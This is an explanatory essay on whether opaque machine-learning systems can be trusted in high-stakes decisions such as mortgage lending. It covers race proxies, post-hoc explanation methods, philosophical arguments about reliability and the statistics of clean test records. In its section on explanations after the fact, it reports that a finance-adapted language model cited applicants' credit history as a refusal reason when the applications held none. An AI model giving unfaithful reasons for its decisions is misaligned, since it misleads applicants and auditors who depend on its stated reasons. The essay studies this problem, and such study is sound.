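# Transparency versus predictability in AI systems: whether opaque learned decision-makers can be trusted in high-stakes settings

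## The mortgage example and the meaning of transparency and predictability

Banks, hospitals, courts and the operators of hazardous plants now use machine learning to make or support decisions. In machine learning, a program works out a rule from past cases, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. A lender can run such a program on the records of old loans and get a formula that estimates how likely a new applicant is to repay. Some of these formulas fit on one page, but others are called opaque models because they consist of millions or billions of numbers, and even people with full access to the numbers cannot follow how an application leads to a refusal.

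People disagree about whether anyone should trust an opaque model when a mistake could make someone lose their home or their life. One camp wants transparency, the degree to which a given audience can find out how a system reaches its decisions. The audience matters because a bank's engineers may be able to find out things its customers cannot. The other camp holds that predictable behaviour is enough if there is good evidence for it, and some add that transparency makes systems less accurate or easier to cheat.

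Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2014) makes an early and compact case for wanting both transparency and predictability. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford, and Yudkowsky was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Their handbook chapter describes an imaginary bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible, because the algorithm never receives the applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. When ten genuine applicants apply, all rated equally qualified by a separate human panel, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones.

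A race-blind rule can still sort applicants by race because other facts on the form carry information about race. Where black and white families live in different neighbourhoods, an address partly reveals race, which makes it what statisticians call a proxy. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that whether the court in the story could find the proxy depended on what kind of model the bank had bought.

### What an auditor could find in each kind of model

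The simplest kind is a points scorecard, which anyone can check by addition. Suppose a bank gives 40 points for two years without a missed payment, 30 for debts below a third of income, 10 for five years at the same address and 20 for living in a favoured postcode, and approves anyone who reaches 70. An applicant with a clean payment record, heavy debts and a long-held address outside the favoured postcodes scores 50 and is refused. The same person in a favoured postcode scores 70 and gets the loan.

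A decision tree reaches a decision through a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant's debts exceed a third of income and, if so, whether the applicant has missed a payment. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected that an auditor reading a tree might discover that it used the addresses of applicants who were born in, or had once lived in, very poor areas. They said the same of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with the probabilities that link them. An auditor can do this only with a short tree, because nobody can keep track of ten thousand branches. Even then, the auditor would learn from the tree only that address affects the decision, and would need data on the racial makeup of each area to learn that address stands in for race.

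Boosted trees lose most of that legibility. The program grows one small tree, measures its errors, grows another tree to correct them, and repeats this for hundreds of rounds. The final score is the sum of the trees' outputs. A person can read any single tree, but address may appear in two hundred of them, raising the score in some combinations and lowering it in others.

A neural network has no questions to read. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) describes the standard layout as an input layer that receives the data, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer that delivers the result. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and passes on a transformed version of the sum. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the past cases. The influence of an applicant's address ends up spread over many weights, none of which has a label. Bostrom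 and Yudkowsky expected that, with a complicated network or a program produced by simulated evolution, it might be nearly impossible to understand why, or even how, the algorithm was judging applicants by race.

Two experiments from 2026 come close to reproducing the mortgage example. Both used language models, which are large neural networks trained on text. Lenders do not normally rely on these alone to score credit, and they usually do worse than established methods on tables of figures. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. One version kept the original neighbourhood data, and the other used data from a mostly white area in the same city region with a similar relative income. The applicant's finances were the same in both, and the applicant's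 race never appeared. Three of the four models refused the minority-area version significantly more often. In the worst case, Hispanic areas in New York, one model refused 54.7% of the minority-area versions and 34.0% of the others.

The gap may be larger than it would be in a real bank. The models were small, the applications had no credit scores, and the text stated each neighbourhood's minority share, which is a much more explicit signal than an address. Still, the researchers found what triggered the refusals by changing the inputs and watching the outputs, without looking inside any of the models. So an investigator can find a proxy that an opaque model uses if they can run the model freely and think to vary the right field.

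It is harder to establish what happens inside a model. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) is a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers writing in their own names. They gave a 12-billion-parameter Google model 1,500 pairs of invented applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of black or of white Americans. Approval rates were practically equal, at 27.13% and 27.27%. They then computed the average difference between the model's internal numbers for the two groups. As the model processed 32 white-name applications it had approved, they added multiples of this difference to shift its internal numbers in the direction of the black-associated names. In certain middle layers, this turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Shifting refused black-name applications the other way had far less effect.

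That result required up to forty times the average difference, so the experiment shows that the network holds a race signal that can sway decisions, but not whether the signal does so in ordinary use. The finding most relevant to the 2014 prediction is that Tripathy and Buckmann could not trace the signal to any particular feature, even though they had complete access to the network and used sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into separate features that people can name.

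### Precedent, luggage scanners and Deep Blue

Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought the bank owed its applicants more than transparency. They argued more generally that when an algorithm takes over work with a social side from people, it must also meet the requirements that society placed on those people.

One of these is predictability to the people the system governs. The paper compares this to the legal rule that binds judges to follow past decisions. People rely on that rule when they sign contracts, because they assume they know how a court will read them. An engineer may find it absurd to tie the future to the past while methods keep improving, but on this view the law's job is less to find the best possible outcome than to give citizens a stable setting in which to plan their lives. Similarly, a mortgage applicant deciding whether to pay off a car loan first needs to know how the system will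 treat that choice.

They also asked for robustness against manipulation. A machine that scans luggage for weapons has to work against people who search for its flaws, such as a shape that stops the scanner from recognising the pistol next to it. Average accuracy on ordinary suitcases doesn't measure this, because smugglers pack to evade the scanner. Somebody also has to be responsible when the system fails. Officials already use procedures to spread the blame until no one carries it, and an impartial machine could make blame even easier to avoid. A human override may not help much, since officials are personally blamed for wrongly overriding the machine but not for wrongly going along with it.

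Later in the chapter, however, they argue that high performance can require giving up some predictability. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played moves that its programmers could not have predicted. Chess has too many positions to store a move for each, and if the programmers had chosen every move themselves, the program would have played no better than they did. To build a champion, the programmers had to give up predicting particular moves, but they could still be justifiably confident that the moves would tend to lead to positions that count as wins under the rules of chess.

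People who defend opaque systems often have Deep Blue in mind, but the comparison only partly applies to lending. Deep Blue's programmers had built its search and knew what it was searching for, so their confidence rested on more than a run of good results. Chess also settles who was right within hours, whereas a bank waits years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether the people it refused would have done so. Bostrom and Yudkowsky pictured an engineer who has no idea how his aeroplane will fly but promises that it is very safe. They doubted that any other kind of guarantee was available for a very general AI, and said that people would need some way to tell a trustworthy assurance from pure hope.

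### Where opacity comes from

In the bank's lawsuit, "nobody knows why" could mean several things. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) summarises three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. A company or a state may keep the mechanism secret. The people affected may lack the expertise to read code. Or the method may be too complex, optimising over so many dimensions at once that the result does not match the way people reason.

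If the bank keeps its scorecard secret, a court order can quickly end the opacity. If the applicant receives the program code but cannot read it, she needs an expert witness. If the bank uses a large neural network, neither the order nor the expert will help her much. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) similarly matches remedies to causes: education and independent advisers for lack of expertise, and simpler models, which may be less accurate, for complexity. Secrecy is hard to remove because companies and governments have an interest in keeping it.

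Calling a system opaque therefore requires saying to whom. Müller treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. When a bank tells a customer that the system has declined her credit card, the bank may well be able to find out why, and then the opacity is a matter of power between the bank and the customer. He contrasts this with systems that the bank's own analysts do not understand, and with what he calls deep opacity, where the analysts could not understand the system however hard they tried.

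However, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that whoever runs the system chooses the algorithm, and so controls how inscrutable it is. A lender that would rather not answer questions about its decisions has a motive to choose a model that it can truthfully say it cannot explain. They also think people exaggerate how much complexity limits disclosure. Even if nobody can follow how a network reaches its decisions, a bank can disclose what data it used to train the network and what it was trying to optimise.

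### Two senses of predictability

Bostrom and Yudkowsky speak of prediction when discussing both precedent and Deep Blue, but in different senses. Deep Blue had predictable performance, meaning its makers knew in advance roughly how well it would do. For a lender, predictable performance means knowing how often, and on which cases, the model will be right. Knowing which cases matters because a model that is right 97% of the time may make nearly all its mistakes on the self-employed. The analogy with precedent is about foreseeability, the ability of the people a system judges to know in advance how it will treat them. A mortgage applicant arguably has a claim to that, though Kasparov had no claim to foresee Deep Blue's moves.

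Four imaginary lenders show how far these come apart.

| Lender | Can applicants find out how it decides? | Predictable performance? | Foreseeable to applicants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neural network with a long, stable record on every type of borrower; applicants learn the result only after applying | No | Yes | No |
| A new neural network with no record; a website gives anyone a binding answer before they apply | No | No | Yes |
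| The network with the long record, plus the website | No | Yes | Yes |
| A published scorecard, new and untested, that adds points according to the interest rate on the day of the decision | Yes | No | No |

The website lets an applicant foresee the network's decisions without knowing how it works. She can type in her figures, see a refusal, then enter smaller debts and see an approval. With the published scorecard, she knows the whole calculation but still cannot tell what result it will give next month. Simple published rules with fixed inputs often do let applicants foresee decisions, and Besold and Uckelman note that if a model is simple enough and fully specified beforehand, one can work out the grounds for a particular decision before the system makes it. But the fourth lender shows that openness alone does not guarantee such foresight.

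### Explanations after the fact

A bank that wants to keep its neural network can try to explain individual refusals afterwards. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Post-hoc explanations use a separate method to account for an opaque model's output after the model has produced it, and two families of these methods are common.

Feature attribution divides the output among the inputs. The best-known version, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 10% and one particular applicant's at 30%, so that there are 20 points to account for. Taking only her income into account moves the estimate from 10 to 14. Taking only her debts into account moves it from 10 to 20. If income comes first, it gets 4 points and debts get the remaining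 16. If debts come first, each gets 10. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives income 7 points and debts 13. For n features the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so software usually has to approximate or exploit the model's structure.

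LIME, another attribution method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the closest copies most, and presents the weights as the explanation. The weighted sum approximates the model, at best, only for applicants very like this one. Besold and Uckelman note that such approximations tend to match the original model less closely the easier they are to understand.

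A counterfactual explanation names a change, preferably a small one, that would have reversed the decision. It suits an applicant who wants to know what to do next, and it doesn't require explaining how the model works. But one refusal usually has several counterfactuals. The applicant who scored 50 on the card above would have got her loan with either lower debts or a different postcode. If the bank tells her only about the debts, its explanation is true, but she won't learn that her postcode also mattered.

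So an explanation can be true and still leave out what a court would most want to know. It can also be unfaithful, meaning that it does not report what drove the output. The language models that Agarwal and colleagues tested had to pick reasons for their refusals from a standard list. One of them, a model adapted for finance, cited credit history more often for minority areas than for white ones in seven of the fifteen combinations of state and group, even though the applications contained no credit history. Mathematicians have also proved limits on what the scores from attribution methods can establish.

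A lender can defend an opaque model by citing its record on past loans, an outside audit, a mathematical guarantee about part of its behaviour, or an explanation of each refusal. The question is what each kind of evidence can show about whether to trust the system, and to whom.

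## Philosophical arguments over whether reliability is enough

Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is reason enough to rely on a system that nobody understands. Most of them write about medicine, and a few about war, but their arguments can also be tested on a loan decision. Suppose that Ana, a self-employed electrician, applies for a mortgage. For ten years her bank has used a neural network that forecasts repayment better than its loan officers did. Ana's score falls just below the cutoff, so the bank refuses her. It tells her, truthfully, that the network has an excellent record and that nobody knows how it arrived at her score.

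### The argument from medicine

The case for accepting the bank's answer usually starts with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Defenders of opaque medical AI build on such examples roughly as follows:

1. When careful trials show that a treatment works, doctors and patients may rely on it even if nobody understands how it works.
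2. The trials justify that reliance. A theory of the mechanism adds little, because plausible medical theories often turn out to be false.
3. Researchers can test an opaque model much as they test a drug.
4. A doctor who picks a less accurate model because it is easier to understand will miss more diseases and order more needless treatment.

They conclude that doctors should use the most accurate model, opaque or not, but only for the task researchers have tested it on.

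Good evidence supports the second premise. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, believing this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. They stopped the trial early because these people were developing lung cancer and dying more often than the comparison group. Lending is closer to medicine than to bridge-building in this respect, because engineers can calculate from well-understood causes what load an arch will bear, while nobody has a theory that good about who repays a mortgage.

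The comparison between a model and a drug is more doubtful. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way every year, but many algorithms change as they take in new data. People also decide how algorithms work, whereas how aspirin works is a fact of nature. Even an algorithm that stays the same can go wrong when the world changes. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that rightly treats doubtful scans as signs of serious cancer when the patient lives near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still overrates the danger to people from that area, and some of them have surgery they don't need. Nobody notices, because it is hard to tell afterwards that a removed tumour would have been harmless. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would expose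 the mistake.

Ana's bank has the same problem, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could run something like a drug trial by lending to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. That would cost money, and the bank would have to repeat the trial as the economy changed. So the third premise can hold for lending, but it does not yet hold for a bank that has only tracked the loans it approved.

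The fourth premise also seems to apply differently to bank lending. A patient gains directly from an accurate diagnosis, while much of the gain from an accurate credit model goes to the lender. A network could improve its overall accuracy by catching more people who would default while rejecting a few more who would have repaid. Ana benefits only if it rejects fewer people who would have repaid.

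### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give trust in opaque systems a more formal basis. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. On this view, someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing that there is a cup on the table even if she knows nothing about optics. Computational reliabilism, which Durán had earlier developed with Formanek for computer simulations, applies the same idea to algorithms. Its central claim is a comparison of two probabilities:

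P(next results are trustworthy | a reliable process produces them) > P(next results are trustworthy | an unreliable process got the earlier ones right by luck)

A run of good results supports trust in the next result only if there is reason to think the run was more than luck. The inequality is weak because it holds even if the first probability is only slightly larger. The case for trust therefore depends mostly on the grounds for calling a process reliable. Durán and Formanek listed four such grounds, and the last column below applies them to Ana's bank.

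| Ground | What people check | At Ana's bank |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Whether the program solves problems with known answers correctly, and whether its results match observed data | Engineers test the software, then compare its forecasts with actual repayments |
| Robustness analysis | Whether a result reflects something real or an accident of how they built the model | Engineers retrain the network from different starting points and see whether Ana still falls short |
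| History of use | How well similar systems and methods have worked before | The bank looks at how such networks did elsewhere, including in a recession |
| Expert knowledge | Whether specialists find the system and its results sound | Experienced underwriters, who assess loan risks, review a sample of files |

None of this requires anyone to follow the network's calculation. Durán and Jongsma put the most weight on expert knowledge in medicine, and they stress that reliability depends on where a system is used. Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Similarly, a network with a good record in one country may be less reliable for a bank that uses it in another.

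They also argue against relying on transparency instead. By transparency they mean a second program that makes the first one interpretable, for instance by producing a heat map of the parts of a scan that mattered. Suppose Ana's bank buys such a program and it attributes her score to her debts. That explanation may be unreliable, because the second program may be as hard to follow as the network and may leave out variables that mattered. The bank would need to establish that the second program is transparent too, which is the same problem it had with the network.

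This is a fair objection to many post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a points scorecard, where the calculation people read is the one that produces the decision. Durán and Jongsma say little about that option beyond asking whether interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI. That depends on how much accuracy such models lose, which researchers can measure. The regress can also stop early, because if testing can justify trust in an opaque network, it should be able to justify trust in an opaque explainer.

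Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose tests of roughly this kind. A single explanation method should first give consistent explanations in relevantly similar cases. Agreement between several methods means little until then, because they could all be wrong together. At the bank, a method that attributes Ana's rejection to her debts should not attribute the rejection of an applicant with an almost identical file to their postcode. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, offers a looser defence, arguing that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand what a system does and justify their decisions. An approximate explanation might help a loan officer in the same way, but it is riskier for Ana, who may spend a year paying down the wrong debt because of it.

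Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. Véliz and colleagues noticed that Durán and Jongsma describe computational reliabilism as not requiring transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. *Response to our reviewers* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) presents reliabilism as an alternative that does not involve looking inside the algorithm. It adds that their list of grounds can be extended, that they have not ranked the grounds, and that trust comes in degrees.

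That makes the theory flexible, but it also lets a bank choose the criteria on which it does well. Schuster and Boge object that it is unclear when test evidence is sufficient and varied enough. They are concerned that a model may get right answers for irrelevant reasons, or produce very different outputs from inputs that people can barely tell apart. Either fault can go undetected through many ordinary tests, and there are also mathematical limits on what a track record can establish.

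The bank may have excellent grounds for believing Ana's score, but Durán and Jongsma don't think a justified belief settles what to do. They describe an algorithm that detects whether a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction. Similarly, if Ana's score means a 6% risk of default, a bank that accepts risks of up to 5% would refuse her, while one that accepts up to 8% would lend to her. The network's record supports the figure of 6%, but the bank still has to defend its cutoff.

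Véliz and colleagues doubt that facts and values separate so neatly. An algorithm that recommends chemotherapy may contain judgements about how much pain a longer life is worth, and if nobody can inspect it, the patient can't find out whether she agrees with them. In lending, somebody has to decide whether a "bad" loan is one that loses the bank money or one where the borrower falls three months behind. The bank can disclose that choice even if it can't explain the network.

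### Comparing machines with people

Suppose a loan officer had refused Ana instead. He would have given her a reason, perhaps that her income was irregular, but he might not have known his real reason. He might have disliked her accent and thought of the irregular income afterwards.

According to Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that there may be a double standard, because we demand a level of explanation from machines that people sometimes fail to reach themselves. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, reports that they also claimed many proposed rules would hold AI to a higher standard of transparency than necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that there may be a double standard, but that asking more of machines is appropriate.

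One reason to ask more of the network than of an officer is scale. A fault in the network affects applicants at every branch, while a prejudiced officer harms only the people who come to his desk. Another reason is that Ana can question an officer, and his manager can judge the answer from long experience of how people think. But Agarwal and colleagues could rerun their models' decisions with only the neighbourhood changed, which would not work with an officer because he would remember the first file. In that respect a network is easier to examine than a person, if the bank allows it.

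Treating bank officers and networks fairly doesn't have to mean asking the same of both. Ana might reasonably expect an officer to give reasons, and a bank that uses a network to give independent testers access to it. Psychologists can study how often officers' stated reasons are false, but evidence that officers deceive themselves doesn't settle the moral question of whether a network's reach entitles Ana to more than she would get from an officer. That evidence might instead show that banks should have been checking their officers more carefully.

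Ross thinks both sides should compare AI systems with experts rather than with ordinary people. Ordinary people have to explain themselves in terms that other ordinary people can follow, but experts often can't. A patient would need something like medical training to understand her doctor's reasoning fully. Ross draws on the philosopher John Hardwig to argue that she can still rationally defer to the doctor, even if she has not done the inquiry herself, could not do it, and could not assess the evidence. Her trust rests on institutions that can grant and revoke doctors' licences, and on independent experts tending to agree. Ross sees transparency mainly as a stand-in for trustworthiness, so an opaque system may be acceptable if people can establish its trustworthiness another way.

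Ross asks three questions to decide when to use an opaque system. Does the decision matter ethically? Could a transparent process, human or machine, do the task equally well? Are the benefits of success greater than both the harm from failing and the harm from not doing the task at all? "Equally well" covers fairness as well as accuracy and speed. Ross has high hopes for opaque AI in areas such as extreme weather, food production and public health, where refusing to use it could do serious harm to vulnerable people.

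Ana's loan is a harder case for Ross's test than for computational reliabilism. The decision plainly matters ethically, and people and scorecards have decided on mortgages for decades. Ross also suggests that opaque AI should take on tasks that neither people nor transparent models have done on the same scale, and accepts that many systems already in use would fail this condition. To meet it, the bank would have to show that a scorecard does clearly worse at its volume of business, which it could test by building one.

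But the analogy with experts has a weakness. A doctor's reasoning is opaque to the patient but not to other doctors, who can catch a bad argument. Nobody can check a deep neural network's reasoning this way. Ross suggests that developers could build several models independently, train them on different data and see whether they agree. That would help, although lenders' models may make the same mistakes if they all learn from similar credit records. Ross also tentatively suggests counting training epochs in place of the long history that human professions have. This seems mistaken, because an epoch is one pass through the training data, and going through the same loans a thousand times adds no evidence about new ones.

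Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people who use opaque systems in medicine or war should think of themselves as handlers of trained animals, such as dogs, and accept responsibility for the results. Wood borrows a distinction between performance trust, which concerns whether a system is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system may hit enemy vehicles every time and take no account of the civilians beside them. Similarly, a credit model could forecast defaults very well while relying on a proxy for race, and evidence about its forecasts would not reveal this.

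Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that the character and judgement of the people in charge can make up for some of what they cannot know about a system. They treat judgement as a finite resource and warn that a person "in the loop" may not be able to intervene. Their main examples are military, and soldiers train for such judgement. A loan officer gets much less practice if he processes two hundred files a day and never learns what happens to the people he refuses.

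### What the bank owes Ana

Ana is not the network's handler, and she did not choose to use it. Even a good relationship between the officer and the network does not settle what Ana can ask for on her own behalf.

One answer is that Ana cannot properly trust the system without some transparency. *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (von Eschenbach, 2021) defends this view, but argues that current methods of explaining opaque systems do little for most observers. Von Eschenbach finds it more promising to make the whole arrangement of people, institutions and technology around the AI more trustworthy. Ross similarly wants institutions that Ana can rely on. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "trust" means. Durán and Jongsma ask when people are justified in believing a result, while Véliz and colleagues treat trust as mainly a state of mind and worry that people have too much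 of it. They wonder whether transparency would make clinicians less complacent, which experiments can test.

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues for a moral right to explanation that doesn't depend on trust. She bases it on what she calls informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to represent her interests and values to those who make decisions about her, and to further them within an institution. People need to know the rules in order to plan, and they need to know what happened in order to challenge a mistake. Vredenburgh is concerned with institutions that people cannot easily avoid. A loan applicant can try another bank, but that helps little if all the banks use similar models.

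Ana's need to plan is a weaker reason for giving her an explanation than her need to challenge the refusal. She could check whether paying off her van would get her the mortgage on a website with binding answers, like the one in the earlier comparison of lenders. The website would be less help in challenging the refusal, because it would show only what the network does with the figures she enters, not whether the bank had recorded her income wrongly or used information she had never supplied.

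Ana is asking about her own case, so the bank would not answer her by replying, as it might, that its record shows few mistakes across many cases. Similarly, if a parole board keeps a man in prison, it is not enough to tell him that its psychiatrist is nearly always right about who will offend again. He wants to know what about him makes him dangerous. Ana also belongs to several groups, and the network's accuracy may differ between them. If it is right about 97% of all applicants, 90% of the self-employed and 99% of electricians, the bank can choose which figure to quote.

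Defenders of reliability can reasonably reply that a scorecard also judges Ana by what happened to other people. Having debts above a third of her income counts against her only because borrowers with such debts have defaulted more often. All credit scoring is statistical, so an interpretable model doesn't treat her as an individual in any deep sense. But it does let her see which group the bank has put her in. She can then argue that she doesn't belong there, perhaps because half the debt is a business loan that a customer has already agreed to pay off.

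We can separate the factual disputes from the moral ones by supposing the bank has proof that its network makes fewer mistakes in both directions than any officer or scorecard, including for the self-employed, and that this will still be true next year. This would settle the worry about outdated data and Ross's question about whether a transparent process would do as well. The argument from medicine would then hold, and the bank would be justified in believing the score. But Ana still couldn't tell whether her score was one of the few mistakes, or do anything about it if it was.

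Someone could argue that a loan applicant gains more from a lower chance of a wrongful refusal than from an explanation, and some applicants would surely agree. But that argument is about how to weigh the two benefits, and further tests of the bank's network won't settle it.

### Challenging a decision without an explanation

Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, distinguishes outward from functional transparency. Outward transparency is honesty about what a system is for, how well it works and whether the customer is dealing with a machine, and any bank can provide it. Functional transparency concerns the system's inner workings, either in general or in a single decision, and may not be achievable. For cases where it isn't, Walmsley tentatively proposes contestability, which would let Ana challenge her score even if nobody can explain it. People don't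 strictly need to know how someone reached a decision in order to challenge it as wrong or unfair.

Walmsley describes several ways to build this in. A person can review the output and treat it as one piece of evidence among others, which also makes clear who is responsible. Developers can ask future users during design what they find accurate and fair. They can also use successful challenges as error signals in training, much as a music service adjusts its suggestions when a listener dislikes a song. Walmsley admits that the music comparison is limited, because a listener and a music service have much the same goals, whereas people facing a court or parole board may not share its goals.

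This would help Ana a lot if a clerk had typed her income as 24,000 instead of 42,000. The bank would only have to show her the data it holds, and she could correct the error without any explanation of the network. It would help her less if the network marked down all self-employed people too harshly, because an auditor with thousands of files could find that pattern, but Ana couldn't find it from her file alone. Walmsley himself notes that bias against a group shows up in statistics, while people can often defend a single biased decision with some plausible argument.

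Review is also difficult for the reviewer. An officer who knows only that the network is usually right has little reason to overrule it at a disappointed applicant's request. He needs separate evidence, such as her tax returns and bank statements, and time to read it. Missing outcomes again limit training on past errors. Walmsley suggests using loans that borrowers repaid despite a bad forecast, but these exist only where the bank lent the money anyway. Contestability can replace an explanation when the complaint is about Ana's data or circumstances, but someone else has to investigate a complaint about the rule itself.

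### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Some philosophers would require AI decisions to be justifiable rather than transparent. They argue that knowing how a system reached a decision is different from knowing whether the decision is right. If Ana is refused a mortgage, a faithful explanation might tell her that her postcode lowered her score. The postcode might stand in for flood damage that would reduce the value of the house, or for the race of the neighbours, and the explanation alone doesn't show which. These philosophers propose that a second program write an argument that the refusal is correct, for example that Ana's income fell below the monthly payment in four of the past twelve months. The program would not be designed to report what the network did.

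This has advantages for Ana, who can check the claim about her income, dispute it or wait until she has had a better year. Supporters add that we ask no more of loan officers, since we don't read their minds but ask whether their stated reasons are sound and consistently applied. Supporters also expect bad decisions to be harder to justify, so the officer could recognize the network's mistakes by a false claim or a gap in the argument.

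That last hope is least convincing near the cutoff, where people most need it. The second program might tell Ana that her credit score is 690 and that a careful bank wants 700. Across town, applicants with scores of 660 might be getting mortgages, with a note that 650 is enough for a bank willing to take moderate risks. Each standard is reasonable and neither explanation contains an error, but the bank is applying different standards to different districts. Supporters of justifiability recognise this danger and want regular audits that compare the justifications given to different applicants. Such audits would catch this pattern, but they again depend on someone who can see many files.

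They also make the bolder claim that a decision can be fair even if the network used inconsistent standards, as long as the officer who made it applied consistent ones. This is plausible if the officer actually decides. An officer who approves everyone with a score of 700 or more, whatever the network recommends, has made the stated standard the bank's actual rule, and the bank could publish it. But if he passes on whatever the network recommends, Ana may raise her score to 700, apply again and be refused again, with a new and equally reasonable letter.

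## What can be proved about a model nobody understands

If Ana's bank wants people to rely on its network's record, it needs to know how much a record of a given length can prove. Statisticians can work this out without knowing how the network reaches its scores.

### How far a clean test record goes

Suppose the bank tests whether its network ever changes a decision when only the applicant's name changes. It runs 10,000 tests on randomly chosen applications, and the decision never changes. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each test independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ.

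The bank can then ask how large p would have to be before a clean run became surprising, meaning that it would happen only 5% of the time. This gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which leaves p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. For the bank, the limit is 3/10,000, so it can say with 95% confidence that the name changes no more than 0.03% of decisions. If the bank handles a million applications a year, the name could still change the decision on up to 300 of them.

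The same rule works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out in a discussion of drug safety. If only 200 of the bank's tests used self-employed applicants, the limit for them is 3/200, or 1.5%, which is fifty times the overall limit.

The calculation is only as good as the bank's ability to notice failures. When a study reports that a drug caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A bank that searched its records for wrongful refusals would find none, because it has no outcomes for the applicants it refused.

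Loan outcomes are also not independent, because many borrowers default together when unemployment rises. So 10,000 loans from one prosperous year reveal very little about how the network will do in a recession, and for that purpose are closer to a single trial.

Testing is much more informative when failures are common enough to count. If 300 of 10,000 borrowers default, the bank can estimate the default rate under similar conditions at roughly 2.7% to 3.3%, even if nobody understands the model that approved the loans.

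### One failure in a billion hours

Operators of dangerous equipment often need failures to be far rarer than this. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) quotes an American aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, although the target excluded software faults. If a system only just met this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure from that system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

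| Target | Clean record needed under the rule of three |
|---|---|
| One failure in 100 decisions | 300 decisions |
| One failure in 10,000 decisions | 30,000 decisions |
| One failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine |

Butler and Finelli (1993) did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter per hour. Testers running one copy of a system that just met this target would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli added that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

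Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion from Bayesian statistics, which describes how evidence should change a person's beliefs. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing should put the probability that it runs for another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, the odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure are even, and the chance that it will run for a million more is about one in a thousand. An engineer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe the system has those odds before testing starts.

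That belief would need good grounds, and Littlewood and Strigini examined the ones usually offered. One is the record of the method that produced the program. If ten earlier programs built the same way all succeeded, someone who started with no opinion about the method should still expect a one-in-twelve chance that the next will not succeed.

Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions and use the majority's answer. If two versions each failed once in 1,000 cases and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same case only once in a million. In experiments the gain was much smaller, partly because some cases are hard for every team. Hard cases would also limit Ross's proposal to compare independently trained models.

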